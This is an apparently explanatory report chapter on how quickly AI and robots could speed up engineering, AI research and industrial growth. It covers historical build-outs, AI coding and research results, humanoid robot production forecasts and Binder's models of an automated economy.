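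The fastest-built AI data centre on record was also a conversion. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed 100,000 AI chips in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. It says this took 122 days and that doubling the number of chips took another 92. The company asked the local utility for 150 megawatts and ran gas turbines on-site because it didn't want to wait for grid power.

Data centres built on open ground have taken longer. In June 2024 the developer Crusoe started work on a site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses. The first two buildings, with a capacity of more than 200 megawatts, were running about 15 months later. In March 2025 Crusoe began six more buildings, which would bring the site to 1,200 megawatts, and planned to supply them with power by the middle of 2026. At that size the site could use as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, and the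 schedule allowed about two years for the whole project.

These are records for single sites, and a site can grow much faster than the industry that supplies it. xAI doubled its chips in three months by buying them from Nvidia, which could have sold them to someone else. The world's stock of Nvidia AI computing capacity was doubling about every ten months, by the figures Trammell and Korinek use.

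### Projects that took much longer

A list of famous fast projects makes building look faster than it usually is, because people seldom cite an ordinary factory that opened on time after three years. Some projects in rich countries have taken more than a decade. Automated builders could avoid some of the causes of such delays but not others.

The owners of the Vogtle nuclear station in Georgia expected two new reactors to open in 2016 and 2017. The reactors opened in July 2023 and April 2024, and the cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. Most of the trouble was technical. The builders began before the detailed design was complete, a factory sent them large prefabricated sections with faults or missing paperwork, and workers later had to redo a lot of electrical cabling. Regulation also slowed the work. In 2012 inspectors found that reinforcing steel in the foundation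 didn't match the licensed design, and the builders had to wait months for approval before pouring the concrete. Money was also a problem, since Westinghouse, which designed the reactors and was in charge of building them, went bankrupt in 2017.

China had similar trouble with the same reactor, which suggests that American law wasn't the cause of most of the American delay. Construction of China's first one, at Sanmen, began in 2009, and it didn't start commercial operation until 2018. Problems with its coolant pumps caused much of the delay. A design that nobody has built before seems to be slow to build even where the state strongly supports it.

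France built reactors much more slowly after it stopped building them regularly. Électricité de France started a reactor of a new design at Flamanville in 2007, planning to finish it in about five years, and connected it to the grid in December 2024. Inspectors had found defective welds and flaws in the steel of the reactor vessel. By then, many of the engineers and welders who had worked on reactors in the 1980s had retired. An AI workforce might lose less expertise between projects, because it could keep records of every weld and copy its skills to new machines, but it would still have to repair a bad weld in a finished building.

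California's high-speed railway was delayed for very different reasons. In 2008 voters approved bonds for the line between San Francisco and Los Angeles, which the state hoped to open by 2020. Construction started in the Central Valley in 2015, and by 2025 no section had carried a passenger. The state had to buy thousands of pieces of land, move utility companies' pipes and cables, and defend its environmental reviews in court. It never had enough money committed to build the whole line. In 2018 the state auditor criticised the railway authority for starting construction before it had the land it needed, which left contractors waiting and raised costs.

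Nearly all the delay in California so far has been legal, financial or administrative. Ordinary builders could have done the work. China started its high-speed line from Beijing to Shanghai in April 2008, seven months before the vote in California, and opened all 1,318 kilometres of it in June 2011. California's route would need long tunnels through mountains, which would take years in any case, but the state had hardly begun them, so they explain little of the delay.

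Faster machines would not have helped California much while the state was still negotiating for land. A government determined to expand its industry could remove that kind of delay, as China did and the American government did during the war. But the faults at Vogtle, Sanmen and Flamanville would have delayed even a builder with unlimited money and permission to build anywhere.

### How much faster one product grows than a whole economy

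Output can grow faster in narrower categories of product. Between 1942 and 1944, the Navy's supply of rockets grew from 330 to 64,039 tons a year, doubling about every three months. Over the same period, ammunition as a whole took 21 months to double, and munitions of every kind took 25. The whole economy was growing at a rate that would double it in about six years.

American output was 92 percent higher in 1944 than in 1939, after adjusting for inflation, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025). That is 14 percent a year, or doubling every 5.3 years. This was very fast for a rich country, but it began at the end of a long depression, when millions of workers and many factories were idle. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* gives an older estimate of 52 percent, which would mean doubling in just over eight years. The difference probably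 comes largely from how statisticians price tanks and bombers, which had no ordinary market.

Industry grew faster than the economy, though not by much. In early 1943 Time magazine reported that the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production was 89 percent above its level just before the war in Europe, but only 16 percent above its level in January 1942. Production experts thought output might rise another 10 percent by midsummer, and that this was about the limit. *U.S. Production in World War II* argues that there was no production "miracle", noting that industrial output rose by 45 percent between 1941 and 1944, compared with 38 percent between 1921 and 1924, when the country was at peace and recovering from a slump.

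The United States increased war production partly by cutting other production. In the War Production Board's figures, which use 1939 prices, annual war output rose by $44 billion between 1941 and 1944, while total output rose by only $24 billion. All other output therefore fell by $20 billion. Consumer purchases fell by only a little over $1 billion, because people bought more of some things as they bought fewer cars and refrigerators. Most of the fall must have been in private investment and civilian government spending, including the building of houses and ordinary factories.

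Output of basic materials grew least. Steel output rose by 8 percent in those three years and refined copper by 1 percent, while munitions output rose more than sevenfold. Aluminium was an exception. Its output nearly tripled between 1941 and 1943 because aircraft makers needed it and the country had made little before. The government mostly didn't try to build many more steelworks, because a new mill would have used steel immediately but produced it over many years, and the government wanted to win the war before then.

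The war is weaker evidence against yearly doubling than it first appears. Binder's growth rates apply to an economy that puts nearly all its output into machines, buildings and the industries that supply them. The United States was putting 40 percent of its output into the war, mostly into goods that would be used up, worn out or destroyed. It was also running short of workers, a shortage that robots would remove. The armed forces grew from 1.6 million to 11.4 million between 1941 and 1944, and the number of unemployed fell below a million. Employment in manufacturing, mining and construction rose by only about a tenth.

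But people who expect yearly doubling can't use tanks or drones as precedents either. The makers of these weapons, like the makers of solar panels and smartphones, could buy what they needed from a much larger economy. The mills, power stations and machine-tool makers did not all double in a year in any of these cases.

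## How much faster design and testing could go

Most of the fast build-outs used designs that already worked, while early reactors built to new designs ran years late. An automated industry would need many new designs, because its factories and machines would no longer have to suit human workers. Its growth would depend partly on how quickly AI could create and test those designs.

### The stages of an engineering project

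Developing a new machine involves six main kinds of work. Some of it can run in parallel, and some has to wait.

| Kind of work | What can run in parallel | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking (choosing a design and working out its details) | Rival designs, and parts that don't touch one another | Each part waits for the sizes and loads of the parts around it |
| Coordination (agreeing on changes and dealing with suppliers) | Dealings with separate suppliers | A change waits until everyone it affects has checked it |
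| Simulation | Thousands of versions, given enough computers | Each run waits for a design to simulate |
| Prototype building | Separate parts, and several whole prototypes | Final assembly waits for the last part |
| Physical tests | Different tests on identical prototypes | Tests wait for a prototype, and the next design waits for the results |
| Approval | Paperwork on finished parts of the design | The final decision waits for the test results |

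The wait between a test and the next design is often the hardest delay to avoid. Engineers can't correct a prototype's faults until they know what the faults are, so a project that needs five rounds of building and testing has to do the rounds one after another.

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 60 spent on thinking, coordination and simulation and 40 on physical work. If AI does the first part 100 times faster, that part takes about four days. The whole project then takes 40.6 weeks, which by the bottleneck formula is about 2.5 times faster. If physical work also goes five times faster, the project takes 8.6 weeks, or about 11.6 times faster than the original. Speeding up the first part any further could then save at most about four days.

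The 60 percent figure is only an illustration. At 90 percent, faster thinking alone would speed up the project about 9 times instead of 2.5. The example also leaves out approval. If a regulator needed another 20 weeks with or without automation, the project would shrink from 120 weeks to 28.6, a gain of about 4 times instead of 11.6.

### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns wherever something else limits the pace. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks even these would soon have to wait for the outside world, because growing cells and testing hardware and materials take time, and many experiments depend on the results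 of earlier ones.

Lack of data is another limit. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that a superintelligence would do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. He adds that some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead, that laws and people's habits slow many changes, and that nothing can break the laws of physics.

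This is his view, and he calls his list of limits a guess. He expects AI to find ways around many of them over time, for example by learning from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals. He thinks major discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as often. Many of them don't depend on one another, so researchers could work on them in parallel, and some past ones could have come much earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

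Amodei therefore rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. His list of limits isn't enough to determine which idea is closer to the truth, because it doesn't include how much time each limit would add. A week-long experiment sets a minimum of a week only if nobody can find a quicker way to learn the same thing.

### How to need fewer or shorter tests

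People who expect faster progress can point to several ways of shortening the physical work. One is to get more designs right the first time. If the 40 weeks in the example are five eight-week rounds, a team that needed only one round would finish the physical work five times faster, even if each round took just as long. Better theory has reduced the number of attempts needed before. An engineer who can calculate the load on a rope can build a footbridge that holds on the first attempt, while builders without that knowledge might have to learn from several that fell.

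A team could also save time by testing many versions at once. Suppose each prototype has a 20 percent chance of working. A team that tries one per round will need five rounds on average, but a team that tries ten different ones per round has an 89 percent chance of success in the first. At eight weeks per round, that cuts the average time from 40 weeks to about nine. This assumes that the prototypes fail independently. If all ten rely on the same wrong assumption about a material, all ten will fail, and the team will have learned little more than from testing one.

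Choosing experiments well can save even more. Suppose one of 1,000 connectors in a long circuit is broken. Checking them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. Testing at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of the faulty half, and so on, finds the break in ten. Good engineers already do this when they can, so AI would help most on problems where the best test is less obvious.

Engineers can also shorten a test by making its conditions harsher. By a common rule of thumb, many chemical reactions double in speed with every 10°C rise in temperature, so a test of how a seal ages could take an eighth of the time at 30°C above its working temperature. But the extra heat may make the seal fail in a way it never would in use.

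Simulation can replace some tests if the equations are right and somebody has measured the materials' properties. A new alloy or a new kind of joint needs physical tests before anyone can simulate it with confidence, so simulation helps least with the most unfamiliar designs.

Some of these gains may also come only once. If AI learned ten times as much from each prototype as people do, projects would need fewer prototypes as soon as it took over. Further improvement would still require more building and testing. AI's advantage would keep growing only if it kept getting better at learning from each test.

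### Whether many capable AIs could build radical technology

Amodei and his critics mostly argue about limits in general, while Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) asks for estimates about particular technologies. It starts from a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI splits this forecast into two claims. It finds it "quite plausible" that automating AI research would quickly produce AIs far better than today's human experts. But it considers it an open question whether enough of those AIs could then build such technologies in a couple of years, and says almost nobody has studied this.

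Epoch AI's main point is that how much AI could speed up design and testing depends on the technology as well as on the AI. A nuclear weapon is probably much harder to develop than an axe, whoever is trying. Epoch AI therefore proposes choosing a technology and defining it exactly, stating how many AIs there are, how capable and fast they are and what machines they control, and then estimating how long they would need to develop it. For example, a researcher might estimate how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive with many AIs as able and as fast as people, and then repeat the estimate for AIs that work a hundred times faster.

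Epoch AI could think of only one public example of such work, Binder's design for a cheap solar power system that robots could build. Forecasts of economic growth don't settle how much faster design and testing could go, because even if output rose a hundredfold, we couldn't tell from that whether anyone had built a particular device. Epoch AI also considers the fast breeding of fruit flies weak evidence on its own, since nobody knows whether the comparison holds for AI.

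The paper argues that engineers can reason about technology long before it exists. It cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space, and Arthur C. Clarke, whose plan for communications satellites was about 19 years early. It notes that these are selected successes. Both men showed that something was possible, but not how long it would take, and the first rocket reached space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's calculation. Estimating the time is probably the hardest part of the proposal.

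Epoch AI answers the common objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by saying that researchers can start with a billion AIs that only match the best human experts. If those could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Smarter AIs might still succeed if the first billion failed, so a study of this kind could support a forecast of fast progress more firmly than it could refute one.

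### A year's programming in eleven days

The best evidence so far on how fast AI can do engineering comes from software. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. The job took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at peak, and would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. If so, the work went roughly 33 times faster.

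Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to the translation, then tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, and two others looked for faults in the result without seeing the first copy's reasoning. These two were told to assume that the code was wrong. The copies added almost 800,000 lines on the first full day, none of which worked yet. Most of the remaining time went into fixing some 16,000 errors that stopped the code from compiling and then getting it to pass Bun's tests. The physical world still caused delays, because a single slow search could freeze the computer's disk for minutes.

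The result passed Bun's existing tests, which include more than a million separate checks, on every type of computer that Bun supports. Sumner reports that it introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, now runs on the new version, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and his figure of a year is only an estimate. The more important qualification is that Claude had a complete working program to copy and an automatic way to check whether each part of the copy worked.

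### What AI companies report about their own research

The companies that build AI report large gains in their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's new code and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck.

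Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, estimated how much research output would grow if researchers produced eight times as much code. He assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. In his simplest model, output then grows by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. He lowers this to about 2.5 because AI helps less with the most important code, though he notes that others at METR disagree. If AI code is also wordier than human code, the figure could be about 2. AI progress also depends on computing power, so by another formula he quotes, a 2.8-fold gain for researchers speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.8.

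The bottleneck formula would limit the gain to a factor of 2 if coding were half the job. Kwa thinks that limit is too strict, because researchers would have had no use for eight times as much code if the rest of the job had held them back that much. But they may have written a lot of code because it had become easy or fun, and he accepts that this would lower his estimate.

Anthropic has also published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. By August 2026 Claude was leading 26 percent of it, up from less than 1 percent in February, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude study how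 staff did them. A separate copy of Claude then rated how automated each task was, so the index depends on Claude's judgement of its own role.

OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments than ever, but they have more computing power too, so the agents may not account for the whole increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest, because the tasks that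 are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

### Research with and without a score

AI does best at research when it can measure its own success. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, Claude has to make a program that trains a small AI model run faster. Its average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. In another experiment, Anthropic's agents worked on how a weak AI model could supervise the training of a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, though their method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. In both cases, people had chosen the problem and how to score the results.

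In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without such a score. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers by human researchers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as if it were a conference submission.

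Both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help. Most of the specialists surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Their research judgement was much worse than their engineering. They started with sensible ideas similar to the human researchers', tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

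The agents also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. More thinking time would probably not have helped much, since they didn't use the time they had.

The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that change will be gradual, both took part, though Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that others can judge. The team also gave one of the questions to a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and got similar results. It hasn't yet tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

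Anthropic has some evidence that AI's judgement is improving. Its researchers found 129 moments when a person working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the person's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. When the person's next step was good, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time. AI that can catch some mistakes but seldom improves on a good decision would save some experiments, but far fewer than people hope to save by choosing experiments better.

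### Why physical engineering is harder to speed up

Software engineers can test the actual program, so a test can show exactly what it will do under the tested conditions. A simulated gearbox leaves out anything the engineers didn't know to include, such as an impurity in the steel, so somebody eventually has to build the gearbox and run it.

Each attempt also takes more time and material with hardware than with software. Claude could write a faulty version of a file, find the error and try again within minutes, using only computing time. A machine builder has to wait for new parts to be cut. Computer chips fall in between. Engineers can check most of a circuit on a computer, but a factory then takes months to make the first chips, and a fault that shows up only in the finished chip can require another round of manufacturing.

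Hardware faults are also harder to correct after delivery. Sumner's team could fix its 19 faults by changing the code, but a weak bearing design may already be in 10,000 robots by the time the first bearing fails. Builders of dangerous machinery therefore need more evidence before they start, and gathering it takes time.

Discussing its own forecasts, Anthropic similarly writes that even AI able to design its own successors would not imply an immediate change in industrial production, though it thinks robotics might quickly follow.

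These differences matter less for Binder's case for yearly doubling, which requires few inventions beyond those that replace workers. In much of the remaining design work, as in the Bun translation, AI would adapt something that already works and could check the new version against the old one. Thousands of such projects could run at once, each delayed mainly by its own prototypes.

Doubling in weeks would need machines that nobody has built, and designing them is closer to the open-ended research that the agents failed at. Doubling that fast would also leave less time for testing. A thousand-hour wear test takes about six weeks. If industry doubled every five weeks, it would more than double before a new part finished its test, and builders would have to either make huge numbers of an untested part or keep making the old one.

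## How long the change to automated industry would take

Even if every robot and factory were already designed, building them would have to start from today's small robot industry. Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast output has grown since 2022.

| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
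| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Robot arms do much of the automated work in factories, but production of them is growing slowest. The International Federation of Robotics counted more than 600,000 new industrial robots in 2025, 11 percent more than in 2024 (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). It expects 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, according to ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026). At the growth rate forecast for 2026 to 2029, annual production would take about ten years to double.

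Humanoid output is growing much faster, though counts differ. The consultancy Omdia estimated about 13,000 for 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, almost four times as many as a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 for the same period, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

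Chinese industry groups claim more. One says that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000 in those six months (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026), and another says over 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). These claims are hard to reconcile with what the two largest makers report. Unitree had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids in its whole history by August (Gasgoo, *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date*, 2026), and AgiBot built its 20,000th robot in September (City News Service, *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*, 2026). Together they have about three-quarters of the market, so the world has probably built only about 50,000 humanoids. The higher counts may include machines that others leave out, such as humanoid bodies on wheels.

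The two research firms expect 50,000 to 60,000 humanoids in 2026, which would mean output was doubling every five to seven months. But growth may be uneven. AGIBOT (2026) reported in March that the company had taken about a year to go from 1,000 robots to 5,000, and only three months to reach 10,000. The next 10,000 took about six months, so the company was still building roughly 5,000 a quarter. Smart Analytics Global expects shipments of half a million by 2030, which would mean doubling about every 16 months until then.

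Few of these robots can replace a worker. Denain and Rivière write that most buyers want them for research or marketing. Smart Analytics Global says that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 percent of shipments in early 2026, but commercial uses can include guiding visitors around a showroom. AGIBOT reports that in one of its best industrial examples, its robots do an assembly job in as little as 13 seconds and succeed more than 99 percent of the time. At exactly 99 percent, a robot working that fast would fail about once every 22 minutes, so someone would have to stay nearby.

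### Factories and gears

If a humanoid robot became good enough to do most manual work and customers wanted as many as they could get, manufacturers would first need to build new factories. That would take at least six months, even in China.

Denain and Rivière base their estimate of the factory space needed for humanoid robots on RoboFab, a plant that makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year in 70,000 square feet and aims for 10,000. If it reaches 60 percent of that target, it will make about as many robots per square foot as a car factory makes cars. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. This would be a large programme, but American aircraft makers added more floor space during the Second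 World War.

Parts may be a tighter limit. Most are plentiful: the world makes 7 billion cameras a year, for example. The scarcest part is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong rotation that a joint needs. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. In Denain and Rivière's parts list, these include six planetary reducers, for joints that carry a lot of weight, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Each supply is enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other customer gets any. If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach that limit in less than two years.

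Skilful hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators, the units that move the joints, in each hand. If other makers built hands that complex, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers. But reducers are easier to make than computer chips, because they need far less precision and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030 under existing plans, and think it could rise 10- to 30-fold if demand jumped.

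### Millions of robots a year, or a billion

Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand jumps at the end of 2027. Manufacturers spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves about two years of full production. They consider an annual rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids by the end of 2030 clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. A rate above 15 million would require unusual luck, and probably humanoids with simple hands. They assume that ordinary managers, engineers and factory workers run the build-up, and they mostly leave out robots that help build robots.

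Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a much higher estimate in *How quickly could robots scale up?*. Manufacturers make about 90 million cars a year, with a total weight of 135 million tonnes. A robot weighs about 80 kilograms, so if car factories switched to robots and produced half as much weight, they could make about 840 million a year. Todd rounds this to a billion, and thinks converted car factories might reach it in under five years. He expects enough demand because robots would get cheaper. If costs fell by a fifth with each doubling of output, a thousandfold increase would bring the price of a robot down from $100,000 to about $10,000.

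Weight is probably a poor guide to how many robots car factories could make, because a robot is light but has many joints, and each one takes work to assemble. Denain and Rivière compare floor space instead, and estimate that converting every car factory in the world would yield only about 80 million humanoids a year. Making a billion a year would also require 2,000 times as many planetary and cycloidal reducers as the world now makes. Makers of car gearboxes could perhaps switch to reducers, but Todd doesn't estimate how long that would take, and he says some other component might run short. He also says that without the car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take about 17 years, even if output doubled every year.

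Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of rapid AI progress, gave the fastest forecast in a comment on LessWrong's copy of *How quickly could robots scale up?* He guesses that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. He thinks the same growth might take five years, at tenfold a year, with people in charge and a wartime level of effort. Todd replied that production didn't grow quite that fast even in the Second World War build-up.

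Kokotajlo imagines that a superintelligence could study the records of carmakers and robot firms and, within a week, plan how to refit factories to make a million robots a year. Carrying out the plan might take six months. To reach a billion a year six months later, output would have to double every 18 days. Nobody has built or refitted a car factory nearly that quickly, so most of the capacity would have to be under construction before the first million robots existed, or the robots would have to come from a new kind of factory. Kokotajlo calls his numbers "wild guesses" and doesn't rule out nanotechnology.

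| | Denain and Rivière | Todd | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids a year | 5 to 10 million plausible | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| When | 3 years after demand jumps | Perhaps under 5 years | About a year after superintelligence |
| Who runs the build-up | People | People, in his basic estimate | A superintelligence, with governments waiving rules |
| Where the robots come from | New factories and some converted ones | Converted car factories | Refitted factories, then perhaps new technology |
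| Supply of parts | Estimated for each main part | Not estimated | Not estimated |

A superintelligence might redesign the robot to need fewer reducers or find a faster way to make them, which could justify a figure well above 10 million. But neither billion-robot forecast explains how the supply of parts would grow fast enough, so for now Denain and Rivière's range is the best supported for a build-up run by people.

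Some people expect the change to take longer even once there is a good robot to copy. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could maintain and expand their own factories, mines and power plants without human labour. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion that are cheap to run and easy to repair.

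Lee's main concern is repair. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor has worn out is worth little, however cheaply it was made. Suppose each joint runs for 10,000 hours on average before it fails. A robot with 30 joints would then break down about every 330 hours, or every two weeks if it worked without stopping. Lee also points to Starship, whose delivery robots already seemed to work well on a university campus six years before the debate. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. This is fair evidence about robots that save their owners only a little money, but weaker evidence about a robot that could do almost any manual job, because manufacturers would have a much stronger reason to solve the repair problem.

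### Rebuilding the rest of industry

Industry may be able to start growing quickly with far fewer than a billion robots. Binder models the transition in the second part of his series. In his model, the United States has about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. The economy's present mix of industries limits growth more than a shortage of robots does, because it produces too little of the machinery and metal that new factories need.

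The model divides the economy into 71 industries, each of which can produce only as much as its equipment allows. Households consume as much as they do today, and all remaining output can go into new equipment. A computer finds the investment plan that moves the economy to its fastest-growing mix of industries as soon as possible. If the end date is far enough away, the plan is much the same whatever the economy is supposed to produce by then. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip does best to get on the motorway early and leave it only near the destination.

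Binder measures progress by energy output, because every industry needs energy and energy supply is the slowest of the essential industries to grow. The table gives the number of years from full automation, using his central estimates of the cost of robots and computing.

| Energy output | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
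| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Machinery and metal production are small industries in the United States, so they can double within months using a modest share of the country's output. Energy supply is already large, and each extra unit takes a lot of equipment, so the industries that make that equipment have to expand first.

Suppose a country's turbine factories can equip a twentieth of its present power supply each year. Without expanding them, it would need 20 years to double that supply. If it first spent a year and a half making the factories 20 times larger, it could then double the supply in one more year. Because equipment makers have to expand first, energy output can't double within two years in Binder's model, even with full reinvestment and plants running day and night. Growth speeds up once they are large enough. In the faster case, the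 second doubling takes 1.4 years and the third 1.1, close to the model's long-run doubling time of about a year.

These figures assume that a new plant starts working as soon as investors pay for it. Binder thinks a realistic construction lag would average 0.3 to 0.5 years across all equipment and buildings, which would lengthen the first doubling in the faster case from 2.4 years to about four. If the economy invests only half its output and the lag is half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. If it invests 30 percent and the lag is a year, the first doubling still takes less than seven years. Investing more than about 70 percent hardly speeds growth, because the industries that make equipment can't expand any faster.

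Taking apart existing buildings and machinery for reuse would save a few months at most. Much of what the country owns is housing, which is of little use for building factories, and most of the rest is already being used to make things people need. Converting car plants could therefore supply robots sooner without doing much to speed up the growth of energy supply.

Four years is probably optimistic for an economy that starts from today's mix of industries. The model assumes a planner who knows in advance what every industry will need, while real investors would build too much of some things and too little of others. It also assumes that automation works everywhere from the first day. Like Binder's growth-rate model, it could miss a shortage of one part, such as reducers. But Binder points out that the economy will probably have shifted towards automation and machinery before full automation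 is possible, which would reduce the time needed.

### Which jobs need hands

In the fifth part of his series, Binder considers whether anyone would know which robots to build. He assumes that AGI has arrived and argues that it could learn to operate machines. People already drive vehicles and control robots from a distance, and he sees no reason why an AI with similar abilities couldn't.

He then works out which jobs a self-expanding industrial economy would need, leaving out most services, and uses a database of American occupations to break those jobs into tasks. The last three rows of the table divide up the one-third of the labour that needs movement and dexterity.

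| Kind of work | Share of the labour | How Binder expects to automate it |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary tasks and remote work | Just over half | Drop the tasks or give them to software |
| Operating vehicles, cranes and similar machines | 6 percent | Add sensors and let AI control the machine |
| Inspecting and measuring | 8 percent | Fixed sensors, or small robots that carry them |
| Manual work in factories | About 17 percent | Robot arms and simple grippers |
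| Manual work outdoors | About 11 percent | Rugged arms on mobile machines |
| Manual installation, maintenance and repair | About 6 percent | Somewhat humanoid robots |

Factory work looks easiest to automate. Robot arms are already stronger and more precise than people, but programming one and fitting it into a production line can cost several times as much as the arm itself, so it is worth doing only for jobs that hardly vary. An AI that could work out how to do the job and notice when something went wrong would remove much of that cost.

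The case for construction is less complete. Binder argues that most of the remaining manual work is coarse and heavy, such as laying pipe or bolting steel beams, and that engineers could put a robot arm on the kind of lift that workers already use. But he admits that he hasn't gone through the tasks one by one, and nobody sells such a machine. He says this is because no controller has been capable enough to make one worth building. That is plausible, but it also means that nobody has tested how well one would survive rain, mud and falling debris.

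### Touch

The best-known objection to forecasts that depend on humanoid robots comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that no robot hand has yet shown general dexterity and that today's humanoids won't learn it. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, but the usual methods of training robots don't try to reproduce touch. A video of someone fastening a button shows how the fingers move but not how hard they press.

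Binder agrees that robot hands are far worse than human ones, but he thinks most industrial work can be done without hands as good as ours. Many tools can attach directly to a robot's arm, and people with numb fingertips can still pick things up, though more clumsily. Some people who have lost an arm use a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and gives almost no sense of touch, to farm, weld and do construction work.

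These examples support Binder's claim that a capable mind can do a great deal with a crude hand. They don't show that today's AI can learn to do the same, which Brooks doubts, so both could be right. Crude hands would also make robots slower. If the work took twice as long, industry would need twice as many robots, but robots are such a small part of the economy Binder describes that this would reduce growth only slightly.

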